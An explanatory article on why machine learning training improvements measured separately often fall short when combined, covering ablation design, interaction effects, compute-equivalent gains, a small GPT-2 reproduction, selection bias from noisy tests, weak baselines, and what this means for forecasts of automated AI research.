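# Why machine learning improvements found separately often do not add up when combined

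## What it means for improvements to add up

A training recipe is the full set of choices made in training a machine learning model, including the architecture, the data, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters), the schedule, and many smaller settings. Researchers mostly improve recipes one change at a time. A team takes an existing recipe as its baseline, changes one thing, trains the model again and reports how much better the result is. Other teams test other changes, often against their own baselines.

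When researchers combine separately found improvements into one recipe, the total gain is often smaller than the separate reports would predict, and sometimes a change that helped on its own makes the combined model worse. Integration therefore includes testing the changes together and fixing what fails. If gains simply added up, it would involve little more than merging code.

Combined gains "fall short" only relative to an expected sum, which depends on how researchers measured each change and on the scale they used.

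### Loss and ablations

Language models are usually evaluated by their loss. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. At a loss of 3.7, the model is about as uncertain as someone guessing among 40 equally likely tokens, and at 3.5, among 33. Training loss is measured on the text the model is learning from, and test loss on text that the researchers held back.

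An ablation is a training run that changes one part of a recipe to measure that part's effect. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineering and computer science researchers, calls a clean set of ablations one of the strongest signs of credibility a paper can offer. It also warns that an ablation does not show whether the components are independent. Researchers need to know this before adding up the results.

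### Two ways to measure one change

We write f(S) for the model's performance when the recipe includes the set of changes S, where higher is better. If the measure is loss, f is the reduction in loss. The baseline's performance is f(none), its performance with change a is f(a), and its performance with both a and b is f(ab).

The add-one-in effect of a change a is the gain from adding it to the old baseline, f(a) − f(none). Its leave-one-out effect is the loss from removing it from the finished recipe, which with two changes is f(ab) − f(b). Both are ablations, and papers report both as "the effect of a", but they measure different things. The statistics guide uses "add-one-in" slightly differently, for a ladder in which each change is added on top of the previous ones. The steps of a ladder always sum to the total effect, even when the changes interact, because each step starts where the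 previous one ended.

The interaction between a and b is the difference between their joint effect and what their separate effects predict:

f(ab) − f(a) − f(b) + f(none)

If the interaction is zero, the changes are independent on the scale used to measure them, and their gains add. A negative interaction can mean redundancy, where both changes fix the same weakness, so the second adds little. It can also mean conflict, where one change makes the other useless or harmful. A positive interaction means complementarity, where one change helps more, or helps only, when the other is present. For example, a higher learning rate might help only after another change has made training stable at that rate.

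Some invented numbers show what this does to the sums. The baseline scores 0 in every row.

| Case | f(a) | f(b) | f(ab) | Interaction | Add-one-in effects, summed | Leave-one-out effects, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Redundant | 3 | 3 | 4 | −2 | 6 | 2 |
| Complementary | 1 | 1 | 4 | +2 | 2 | 6 |
| Conflicting | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | 6 | −2 |

Suppose a paper reports that its two changes have separate effects of 3 each, while the whole recipe gained only 4. If the researchers measured those effects by adding each change to the old baseline, the changes are redundant, and a laboratory could drop either one and keep three quarters of the gain. If they instead removed each change from the finished recipe, the changes are complementary, and dropping either one would lose three quarters of the gain.

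With two changes, the total gain equals the sum of their add-one-in effects plus the interaction. Each leave-one-out effect equals the matching add-one-in effect plus the interaction, so the leave-one-out sum includes the interaction twice. So the add-one-in sum is the total minus the interaction, and the leave-one-out sum is the total plus the interaction. With three or more changes, there are also three-way and higher interactions, and the two sums no longer differ from the total by exactly equal and opposite amounts.

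A shortfall therefore means little until one knows how the ablations were designed. Redundancy alone can make leave-one-out effects sum to far less than the total improvement. *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) describes a likely case. The researchers built a model that maps features such as rivers and roads, then removed four of its components one at a time. The full model scored 0.5582 on a measure of overlap between the predicted and true areas. The removals lowered the score by 0.0133, 0.0073, 0.0060 and 0.0018, which sum to less than a third of the total improvement. The paper attributes this to overlapping roles among the components, so that the others compensate when one is removed. That fits the redundant row of the table. But the researchers never trained a version with all four components removed, so f(none)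 is missing and nobody can calculate the interaction. They also ran each configuration only once.

### Gains multiply in compute and bend in loss

Loss is an awkward unit for comparing improvements, because lowering it by 0.05 can take little compute or a great deal, depending on the model's starting loss. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed using compute as the common unit. They measure the performance of a model trained with an amount of compute C, measure it again with the improvement, and then estimate the compute C′ that the unimproved model would need to do equally well. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain. An improvement that helps as much as five times the training compute has a gain of 5. They caution that a gain of 5 on one benchmark need not make the improvement as useful overall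 as five times the compute, because extra compute tends to improve performance on a wide range of tasks.

Davidson and colleagues were considering techniques applied after training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to training recipes. If a new recipe matches the old one's performance with half the compute, the gain is 2.

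On this scale, independent gains multiply, so a change worth 2× and another worth 3× should together be worth 6×. Gundlach and colleagues note that conventional accounts of algorithmic progress assume most gains behave this way. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so two 2× changes add up to two doublings. If f in the formulas above is the logarithm of the compute-equivalent gain, an interaction of zero means that the gains multiply.

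Even when the compute gains from separate changes multiply perfectly, their reductions in loss do not quite add. Text is partly unpredictable, so loss has a floor that no model can get below. Gundlach and colleagues put the floor at 1.9 for their data and found that the part above it, the reducible loss, falls in proportion to C^−0.093 for a modern transformer (the architecture behind most current language models), where C is compute. Doubling the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 2^−0.093, or about 0.938, a cut of 6.2%. Two independent changes that are each equivalent to doubling the compute act together like quadrupling it, which multiplies the reducible loss by 4^−0.093, or about 0.879, a cut of 12.1%. This is less than the 12.5% you get by adding the two separate cuts, because the second change removes 6.2% of only the reducible loss that remains after the first.

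So a small part of any shortfall in loss comes from arithmetic alone, about 3% of the predicted gain for two 2× changes. This arithmetic shortfall grows with the size of the gains. Two independent 10× changes would cut reducible loss by 34.8%, while addition predicts 38.6%. Few single changes to a recipe come close to 10×, and arithmetic would not explain why a team got only half of its expected gain.

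Gaps also appear on the compute scale, where no such bend can explain them. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer and replaced its parts with older versions, one at a time. The separate effects of replacing four of those parts (the activation function, the normalization, the way the model encodes word positions and the learning-rate schedule) multiplied to 3.55×. A model with all four older parts was only 1.33× less efficient than the modern one.

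Since these are in effect leave-one-out measurements, the excess suggests that the improvements are complementary. The paper compares this to putting a Model T engine in an otherwise modern car. The engine might run far worse than it did in the original Model T, so swapping parts one at a time would overstate each part's share of a century of progress. The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, because the 1.33× comes from curves fitted across many model sizes, while individual training runs give 2.7×, which is much closer to 3.55×.

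### Five changes to a small language model

The programmer Giles Thomas has published on his blog a complete set of numbers for add-one-in effects, all of which he measured himself in one codebase. He wanted to train a language model from scratch that would match GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. His model had 163 million parameters and was trained on about 3.26 billion tokens of web text. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32a* (Thomas, 2026) describes his plan to train a baseline on a rented machine with eight graphics processors, test each change alone against it, and then combine all the changes that helped. The baseline run took about three hours and 24 minutes.

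He scored each model by its average loss on about 19.7 million held-out tokens, a test that *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* (Thomas, 2026) describes in detail. The baseline scored 3.692 and OpenAI's GPT-2 small scored 3.500 on the same text, leaving a gap of 0.192 to close. Five changes looked worth keeping.

| Change | What it does | Gain alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient clipping | Caps the size of any single update, to limit sudden spikes in loss | 0.013 |
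| QKV bias | Adds learned constants to the attention layers, where each token draws on earlier ones | 0.022 |
| Lower weight decay | Weakens the pull of parameters towards zero, from 0.1 to 0.01 | 0.049 |
| No dropout | Stops switching off a random 10% of the model's internal signals during training | 0.050 |
| New learning rate | Raises the peak step size from 0.0004 to 0.0014, with a gradual rise and then a decline | 0.090 |

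The five gains sum to 0.224, more than enough to pass GPT-2 small. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32j*, Thomas did not expect the combined gain to equal that sum. He had tested the new weight decay with the old learning rate and the new learning rate with the old weight decay, and he knew that the two settings affect each other in simple forms of training. Each run cost more than US$50, so he tested only three combinations rather than all of them.

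| Recipe | Test loss | Joint gain | Separate gains, summed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping, no dropout, new learning rate | 3.590 | 0.101 | 0.153 |
| The same, plus lower weight decay | 3.578 | 0.114 | 0.202 |
| The same, plus lower weight decay and QKV bias | 3.604 | 0.087 | 0.224 |

All five changes together produced 39% of the sum of their separate gains. They did very slightly worse than the new learning rate alone. The best recipe Thomas tried left out QKV bias and produced 56% of the sum of its four changes' separate gains.

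The bend in the loss scale accounts for very little of this. With the floor of 1.9 from Gundlach and colleagues, five independent gains of these sizes should have come to about 0.214 instead of 0.224, against the 0.087 that Thomas got. A rough conversion into compute, using their exponent as well, makes the disappointment plainer. The separate results promised the equivalent of 3.9 times the training compute. The five changes together gave about 1.7 times, and the best four about 2.0. (Gundlach and colleagues fitted those figures to much smaller models on different web text, so they are good only for a sense of proportion.)

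Two of the changes have both an add-one-in and a leave-one-out measurement. One of them, QKV bias, improved the baseline by 0.022 but made the five-change recipe worse by 0.027. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32d*, counts 27,648 extra parameters for it, less than 0.02% of the model. The loss spikes had looked smaller in the run that tested it alone. After the combined runs, he guessed that the bias adds some stability that the learning-rate schedule also provides, and that the two then interfere with each other, but he had no run that could test this.

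Lowering weight decay produced a gain of 0.049 alone but 0.013 in the four-change recipe, a drop of about three quarters. Thomas was pleasantly surprised that it still helped at all, and wondered whether this was because his optimizer, AdamW, separates weight decay from the rest of the update.

Even without these two, the recipe with only clipping, no dropout and the new learning rate fell 0.052 short of the sum of its changes' separate gains. None of the three runs can show which of those changes lost value when combined.

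Removing dropout is the change least likely to explain the shortfall. Thomas later rewrote the model in JAX, a different programming framework, and trained it with the settings from his best recipe. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 34b* (Thomas, 2026) reports a test loss of 3.477 with dropout and 3.420 without. This is close to a leave-one-out measurement, and the difference of 0.057 is if anything larger than the 0.050 measured from the original baseline. Thomas had guessed beforehand that removing dropout would be fairly independent of the other changes. The run with dropout ran out of memory twice and had to restart, so the comparison is a bit less precise than it looks.

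### How much of the shortfall could be luck

Nearly every figure in the experiment comes from a single run, and results vary between runs because the model starts from random parameters and dropout adds randomness during training. To measure this variation, Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, retrained the unchanged baseline with different random seeds. The standard deviation of the test loss was between 0.009 and 0.015, depending on which source of randomness he varied, but each estimate came from only three runs.

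The 0.013 gain from weight decay in the combined recipe is therefore about the size of the noise, and the harm from QKV bias could also be due to chance. The differences between the separate and combined results are larger, at 0.036 for weight decay and 0.049 for QKV bias. But each difference comes from four noisy runs and is roughly two standard deviations, so the evidence is only suggestive.

The baseline was also unlucky. Thomas tried seven seed settings with the baseline recipe, and their losses averaged 3.674. The run he had used for every comparison was the worst of the seven, at 3.692. An unlucky baseline makes the changes compared with it look better. The sum of the separate gains includes this bad luck five times, once per change, but the joint gain includes it only once, so it creates a shortfall even among independent changes. Measured from the average of the seven, the separate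 gains would sum to 0.137 and the five changes together would give 0.070, which halves the shortfall from 0.137 to 0.067. This correction probably goes too far, because most of the changed models started from the same initial parameters as the unlucky baseline and would have shared some of its luck. However, Thomas had kept only changes that looked good in their single trials, which favours lucky ones and so tends to inflate the separate gains.

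As a last check in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32k*, Thomas (2026) retrained the baseline and the best four-change recipe on his own computer, using the same batch size as on the rented machine. The baseline got 3.684, almost the same as before. The four-change recipe got 3.538, which was 0.040 better than on the rented machine, although both runs of the recipe started from identical parameters. The joint gain on his own computer was 0.146 instead of 0.114, or 72% of the sum of the separate gains instead of 56%.

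## Three views of how far separate findings combine

People who build and study language models would disagree about what causes a shortfall like the one Thomas found. Some think that gains mostly add up, so a team should expect to lose only a little when it combines them. Sceptics reply that most reported gains depend on the setup that produced them, which leaves little to combine. Others think that many of the gains are real but that combining them is a separate job that takes further work and can fail. Few people hold any of these views in a pure form, and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, has made statements that support two of them.

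### The case for stacking

The stacking view starts from how much the field has improved overall. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a formula in which the loss depends on the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the year of publication. In this formula, each year of research has the same effect as multiplying the parameters and the data by fixed factors. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that pace, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of about 22,000 between 2014 and 2023.

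This whole estimate depends on gains multiplying. For example, Ho and colleagues put the transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 7.2× and concluded that it supplied about 20% of the algorithmic progress of those nine years. They got the 20% by dividing logarithms, which makes sense only if gains multiply. 22,000× is a little over 14 doublings, and the transformer accounts for nearly three of them.

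But Ho and colleagues did not test individual changes, and they acknowledge that their method cannot measure them reliably. Each model in their data also comes from a finished training recipe, from which its builders had already dropped whatever they found did not work. The data would show rapid progress if gains combined well, but also if laboratories lost half of the gains they found and kept finding more.

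Davidson and colleagues doubted that individual gains multiply, although Gundlach and colleagues attribute this assumption to them as well. They described the product of the individual gains as what "one might naively expect", and suspected that the true figure is much lower when several techniques serve the same task.

Davidson and colleagues found that the largest gains in their survey came from combinations of techniques. One was InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that learned to follow instructions, with a combined gain of more than 3,900×. This is the product of more than 30× from training on human demonstrations and more than 130× from further training on human preferences. Because the 130× was measured against a model that already had the first technique, the product cannot show whether the two techniques interact. The researchers also had little confidence in the individual figures, and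 noted that few studies report both separate and combined results.

An OpenAI researcher also applied the stacking view to future progress. Discussing the training of the company's GPT-4.5 model, he expected a new stage of research spent "stacking data efficiency wins: 10% here, 20% there", and thought it a little foolish to predict that this would hit a wall. If such wins multiply, five gains of 10% and five of 20% would together make training data go four times as far. Public contests to train a small model faster seem to show the same stacking on a smaller scale, with each entry building on the last record.

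In Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, Dean similarly credited the quality of Google's Gemini models to "a whole bunch of things up and down the stack" that "really combine". Like Ho and colleagues, though, he was looking at finished models, after someone had decided what to include.

### The case that most gains are local

A change that fixes a weakness in one team's baseline looks like an advance, but it won't help a team whose recipe never had that weakness. Google researchers suspected something like this after re-implementing many published modifications of the transformer.

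Even very successful changes can depend on what they are combined with. Adam, the family of optimizers that includes the one Thomas used, makes transformers train more efficiently. But Gundlach and colleagues point out that most of the best LSTMs, an older type of language model, used other optimizers. Someone who had tested Adam only on LSTMs might reasonably have decided not to use it for transformers.

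Whether a change helps can also depend on model size. Ho and colleagues expect some tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) and some settings to lose their value as models grow, while newer methods may do little for small models. The experiments in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) are consistent with the point about small models. Changes that the study had classed as dependent on large amounts of compute did nothing for a small model or made it slightly worse. The most important advances tended to be in this group. Other changes helped at every size the researchers tried, so some findings are more local than others.

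Sceptics can also point to selective reporting. Davidson and colleagues warn that researchers may be tempted to choose benchmarks and measures that favour their own method. Researchers are also more likely to compare a method's benefit with that of extra compute when the result makes the method look good. The largest published gains may therefore be partly due to weak comparisons, and may not carry over to other data.

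If the sceptics are right, the name "integration problem" is misleading, because much of the gain disappears before anyone combines the findings. The remedy would be better baselines and repeated tests, and more work on merging would help very little.

### The case that combining is a job of its own

The fullest account of the remaining view comes from a February 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*. Shazeer co-invented the transformer, and he and Dean are two of Gemini's three co-leads. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked how they work out which of the many things in a large model help and which hurt.

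Shazeer said he likes to invent in isolation first, with a simple codebase that a researcher can copy and alter, and some baselines for comparison. He dreams of waking up with an idea, writing the code and getting initial results the same day. Dean added that this is possible at small scale, where an experiment takes an hour or two instead of two weeks. The next steps are some scaling up and then integration, when Shazeer said you want to "stack all the improvements on top of each other" and see whether they work together at large scale.

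Dean said that improvements might not add up because two changes that seem independent can turn out to have "some funny interaction", perhaps between the way the model takes in video and the way training updates its parameters. So the team periodically combines a group of changes to check that those that looked good separately also work well together. If they do not, it tries to understand why.

When Patel asked how often changes fail to stack well, Shazeer answered, "It happens 50% of the time." Dean agreed, but added that they never try to stack most ideas because the first experiment on them is disappointing. They scale up the promising ideas individually, then combine those that still look good with other promising changes. Sometimes they find that the combination "didn't really work that well" and start debugging.

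Shazeer's 50% is an offhand estimate, and it is unclear what it counts. He may have meant that half of all changes fail when combined with the others, in which case a team with ten good changes can expect to keep five. Or he may have meant that half of all bundles contain a problem, which is a much milder claim. A bundle of ten changes contains 45 pairs, so if one clashing pair spoils a bundle, half of such bundles would fail even if only 1.5% of pairs clashed. He also did not say whether a failure means losing some of the gain or making the model worse.

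Whatever the figure measures, it applies to ideas that had already survived two rounds of testing at Google. Someone collecting changes from published papers can probably expect worse results. Earlier in the interview, Shazeer had said that if you are brilliant and have an idea that seems certain to work, it has a 2% chance of working. That was a quip, but it is consistent with the sceptics' view of ideas at the early stages. Google's tests may remove most of the local gains before anyone tries to combine them.

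Other remarks in the interview suggest why merging takes so much work. Shazeer said that as models get bigger, more things are "fighting you", and you do not always know which. You may have stored the model's numbers with too little precision, or the data may have a problem. Each fault may make the model only slightly worse, so the team may not notice it. Dean called this a problem with neural networks in general, because they tolerate noise and compensate for mistakes.

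The merged system also has to stay simple enough to run and maintain. Shazeer said that complexity slows things down and adds risk, but that every researcher wants his own inventions to go in. A change can therefore be a real improvement and combine well with others, yet add too much complexity to be worth including.

Finally, merging may be hard to speed up. Dean recommended testing 100,000 ideas at a thousandth of full scale and scaling up the promising ones, and he thought automation could make this search 100 times faster. Shazeer replied that experiments at the largest scale do not speed up, because there is still a single run, and brilliant people have to study it together to work out why it is or isn't working. Dean answered that more and better hardware would help.

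### What forecasts assume about parallel research

If AI systems take over AI research, the number of researchers working at once could grow enormously. How much this speeds up progress depends partly on how well their findings combine. Forecasters often use a model associated with the economist Charles Jones, which can be written as:

growth rate of A = c · L^λ · A^(−β)

A is the quality of the technology, here AI algorithms, and L is the amount of research effort at a given time. The parameter β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, and c is a constant. The exponent λ represents what Jones called the "stepping on toes" effect. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the speed of progress, for instance because they duplicate each other's work.

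| λ | Twice the researchers | Ten times | A thousand times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× faster | 10× | 1,000× |
| 0.7 | 1.6× | 5× | 126× |
| 0.4 | 1.3× | 2.5× | 16× |
| 0.1 | 1.07× | 1.3× | 2× |

We can learn more from history about the ratio λ/β than about λ. In steady growth, this ratio equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. If better algorithms provide proportionally more AI researchers, progress accelerates when the ratio is above 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares these two growth rates and finds that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. But two fields with the same ratio can have very different values of λ, and λ determines how much research speeds up when the workforce suddenly grows.

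Forecasters have little evidence to guide their choice of exponent. Tom Davidson, lead author of the 2023 paper on compute-equivalent gains, wrote in a forum comment that he would now use about 0.4 as his median, but that there is "really not much evidence pinning this down". The choice affects their forecasts. *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*, a discussion of an older forecasting model of Davidson's, reports that lowering the exponent from 0.7 to 0.1 made the forecast date for full automation five years later on the model's best-guess settings and two years later on its aggressive ones.

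Others have objected to how precise such models look. One reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* saw no justification for its estimate of diminishing returns to parallel labour, and worried that readers would mistake formal presentation for evidence. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues more broadly that the existing estimates rest on weak data and misspecified models.

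These models mostly leave out integration or include it only implicitly in λ. Forethought's analysis considers two major obstacles to runaway progress: limited compute for running experiments in parallel, and the time it takes to train each new generation. Merging findings is different from both, although it also uses compute and time. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* comes closer to addressing integration because it draws attention to the time needed to get from one AI system to a better one. Growth can become infinite in finite time only if that interval shrinks rapidly towards zero, and slow merging would prevent that.

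A newer model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds feedback between research sectors and from economic output to research funding. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. In the model, bottlenecks do not overturn this result if automation advances fast enough.

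*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) is the most direct attempt to include integration. Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, objects that the standard models put no ceiling on how much adding researchers can speed up progress. With λ at 0.4, going from a million researchers to a billion speeds up progress by the same 16× as going from one to a thousand. He finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, build and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

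Trammell therefore models useful research effort as limited by whichever is scarcer, the raw effort or the "parallelization technology" for dividing work, coordinating it and integrating the results. If this technology improves as fast as research effort grows, the usual forecasts hold. If it improves more slowly, an explosion of progress takes longer or, in the worst case, doesn't happen, and growth is only exponential. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, and he still expects automation to produce an explosion.

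He also writes that economists and AI forecasters have so far left parallelization technology out of their models entirely. That would include the AI Futures Project's model, which he mentions only when discussing another route to faster progress, AI systems with better judgement about what to research. His proposal still combines merging with every other kind of coordination, so it gives no separate estimate of how much of the limit comes from merging.

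Suppose a laboratory spends ten months finding and testing changes and then two months merging them. Unlimited researchers might shrink the ten months to almost nothing, but merging would still take two months, so progress could be at most six times faster. A fixed exponent above zero cannot represent this ceiling, because it implies that adding researchers always speeds up progress.

### Where the views part

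The three views disagree about whether the separate gains are real, whether they transfer to another team's recipe, and whether they interact once combined. Suppose five papers each report a gain of 1.1×, which should multiply to 1.61×, but a team that merges the changes gets only 1.22×. This shortfall could arise because some of the gains weren't real, because they didn't transfer, or because the changes interfered with each other.

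The team can learn more by adding each change alone to its own recipe. If each gives about 1.04×, combining them lost nothing, since five gains of that size multiply to 1.22×. The sceptics would be right, and repeating the original experiments with new random seeds would help show whether the gains failed to transfer or were never real. If each change still gives 1.1× alone, the loss comes from interactions between the changes when they are combined.

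It is less clear whether many people or machines can merge findings in parallel. Separate teams could check for clashes pair by pair if most clashes involve just two changes. But if a change's value depends on everything else in the recipe, the teams may have to test whole combinations, and ten changes can be combined in 1,024 ways.

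## Whether the separate gains are real

Combined changes can fall short of their expected total gain even if they don't interact, because the separate gains may have been overstated. Gains are overstated because researchers keep the changes that did well in noisy tests, and because they often compare new methods with poorly tuned baselines.

### How picking winners inflates their gains

Suppose a team tests many changes with one run each. The measured gain m of a change is its true gain g plus run-to-run noise. Assume that the true gain and the noise are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and that their variances are t² and s² respectively. Half of all changes then do harm.

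Once the team has seen m, the probability of each possible g is proportional to the chance that a change has that true gain, times the chance that noise made up the difference:

exp(−g²/2t²) · exp(−(m − g)²/2s²)

This product is a normal curve in g, so its mean lies at its peak. At the peak, g/t² = (m − g)/s², and solving for g gives:

expected true gain = m · t²/(t² + s²)

If true gains vary as much as the noise (t = s), the fraction is one half, and a change that seemed to lower the loss by 0.02 will on average lower it by 0.01. If the noise has twice the standard deviation of the true gains, the fraction is one fifth.

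Suppose t = s = 0.01 in units of loss, and the team tests 100 changes and keeps the 20 with the largest measured gains. Measured gains have a standard deviation of 0.014, and the top fifth of a normal distribution averages 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. The 20 chosen changes therefore have an average measured gain of about 0.02 and a total of 0.40, but their expected true total is 0.20. Even if the changes add perfectly, the combined recipe will gain only about half the total measured in the separate tests, and on average two of the 20 changes make the model worse.

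Adding up more winners does not average out the bias. Lucky and unlucky errors tend to cancel across all 100 changes, but most of the unlucky ones are in the 80 changes that the team discarded. The bias therefore grows in proportion to the number of winners, while the random uncertainty in their total grows only with the square root of that number. In the example, that uncertainty is about 0.03, far too little to explain a shortfall of 0.20.

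Companies that test changes to their websites have the same problem. Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, studied it at Airbnb, where teams ran many experiments at once and launched the features that did well. Adding up the measured effects of the launched features overstates their combined effect, so Lee and Shen developed a way to estimate and subtract this bias. *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, a paper from Amazon, uses the same normal model as above. It shows that shrinking each measured effect in this way makes the total right on average, even after selection, provided that the company has correctly judged how true effects are distributed. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, add that the bias is larger when the bar for selection is higher or the true effect is smaller.

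The distribution of true gains from changes to training recipes is not well known. If most ideas do harm, as Shazeer's quip about a 2% success rate might suggest, the average true gain is below zero and the estimated gains of the winners shrink further. With an average of −0.01 in the example, a measured gain of 0.02 would shrink to 0.005. But if most ideas do nothing and a few help a great deal, the formula shrinks the largest measured gains too much.

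A comparison is also noisier than a single run, because the baseline run is noisy too. If the two runs are independent, their difference has 1.4 times the standard deviation of one run. By Thomas's figures, that would be 0.013 to 0.021, about as large as the two smallest gains he kept.

Averaging four runs of every change and four of the baseline would raise the fraction in the example from 0.5 to 0.8. Retesting only the 20 winners and the baseline, with new random seeds, takes less compute. The team can then discard the original measurements, because the luck that made a change a winner does not carry over to a new run.

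### When the baseline is weak

Repeated runs cannot correct for a badly tuned baseline. Researchers who propose a method spend time finding settings that suit it, while the baseline often keeps settings from an older paper. The measured gain then includes the benefit of better tuning, which the baseline could also have had.

A laboratory that merges several such findings counts this benefit once per paper. Suppose that a better learning rate alone doubles efficiency, and that three papers each compare a well-tuned new method with the same badly tuned baseline. If each method really improves efficiency by 1.1×, each paper reports 2.2×, and the three reports multiply to 10.6×. A recipe with all three methods and a good learning rate would be only 2.7× as efficient as the old baseline. A laboratory that had already tuned its learning rate would gain just 1.33× from the three methods. Measured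 against the old baseline, the methods would look redundant, because all three papers corrected the same badly tuned learning rate.

*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, DeepMind and Oxford, 2017) showed how much tuning could matter before transformers became dominant. It compared LSTMs with two newer architectures, the recurrent highway network and NAS, which an automated search had discovered. An automatic tuning program chose settings such as the learning rate, dropout and weight decay for all three architectures. The program needed about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs.

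They measured performance by perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. The table gives results on the Penn Treebank, a small standard collection of text. The published models had 24 to 28 million parameters, and the retuned ones had 24 million.

| Architecture | Published perplexity | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
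| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest architecture, went from last to first. Even with 10 million parameters it reached 59.6, better than the 62.4 published for a NAS model more than five times its size. Part of the LSTM's improvement came from changes to the model, such as extra connections between layers, so the table doesn't show the effect of tuning alone. The highway network improved much less. Melis and colleagues thought this was probably because its inventors had already tuned it more extensively. They considered such tuning almost unavoidable when developing a new model, so a baseline can be weak without any bad faith.

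They also retrained their own winners with new seeds to check how much luck had helped. Results varied by about 0.4 perplexity on the Penn Treebank. The original winning runs had scored about one standard deviation better than the average rerun, so luck mattered far less here than the baseline did. That advantage is small for a winner picked from so many trials, probably because the settings differed from each other by much more than the noise (in the formula, t was much larger than s).

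A baseline can also look weak because researchers measure it too early. The learning rate usually falls gradually at the end of training, and models perform best only once it has finished falling. Suppose a baseline takes 100 hours to finish its schedule and a new method takes 80 hours for the same number of steps. At 80 hours the new method is finished, but the baseline's learning rate is still high, so the baseline looks worse than it would have if its schedule had also ended at 80 hours.

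Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, found this mistake in several papers and retested six methods of three kinds:

- Layer stacking trains a shallow model and copies its layers to make a deeper one, while layer dropping skips random layers during training.
- Selective backprop and RHO loss choose which examples the model should learn from.
- Lion and Sophia are optimizers meant to replace AdamW.

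They trained two older language models, BERT and T5, for 6, 12 or 24 hours, but tested the methods for choosing examples only on BERT. They converted all training times to their equivalents on a reference machine, tuned the settings of every method, and set each learning-rate schedule to end when the time ran out.

The gains disappeared against a baseline whose learning rate had fully decayed. After 24 hours, no method beat that baseline on later language tasks. Layer stacking came closest, but it helped only in short runs. With T5 it scored 38.9 after six hours, against the baseline's 34.2, and it still scored 38.9 after 24 hours, when the baseline had reached 39.5. Sophia showed no speedup on BERT even when Kaddour and colleagues left its extra calculations out of the time budget, so those calculations do not explain its failure. All of these runs used a single graphics processor for at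 most a day, so they cannot rule out benefits in much longer training.

### Eleven optimizers with careful tuning

The most thorough test of this kind covers optimizers, for which researchers had claimed some of the largest gains. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the models on one to eight times the standard amount of data, which is about 20 tokens per parameter.

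They began with six combinations of model size and data. For each optimizer, they tried a range of values for one setting while holding the others fixed, and kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They cycled through the settings until no new value met that threshold. For AdamW, they tuned eight settings, including the learning rate, weight decay and batch size.

Repeating the full search for every larger model would have taken too much compute. For six further combinations of model size and data, they retuned only the settings whose best values had shifted as either changed. They then fitted curves to predict the best settings at 1.2 billion parameters. To check the predictions, they ran the full search for AdamW at that size, and the loss it found was within 0.003 of the loss with the predicted settings.

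They expressed each speedup as a compute-equivalent gain, but measured it in training tokens instead of computation. This leaves out the extra computation per step, which they put at under 10% with good code.

| Optimizer | Claimed speedup over AdamW | Speedup in the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2× | None of note below 0.5 billion parameters |
| MARS, Cautious AdamW | 2× | Under 1.2× on average for optimizers of this type |
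| SOAP | 1.4× | About 1.3× for small models, 1.1× at 1.2 billion |
| Muon | 2× | 1.3–1.4× for small models, 1.1× at 1.2 billion |

Poorly tuned baselines explain much of the gap. Many of the earlier papers had used a baseline with settings from OpenAI's GPT-3. Wen and colleagues found that changing its learning rate alone could make training up to twice as fast, which matches the speedup claimed for most of the new optimizers. SOAP's inventors were among the few who had tuned their baseline separately, and their claimed speedup was the closest to the retest result.

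A gain measured against a carefully tuned baseline can still disappear in another codebase. Sophia's developers tuned the learning rate of their baseline, AdamW, but their code did not fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it would otherwise have been.

Giving every optimizer the same settings would have been unfair because their best settings differ. Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1. On one of the larger tests, doubling SOAP's learning rate from its best value erased its lead over MARS.

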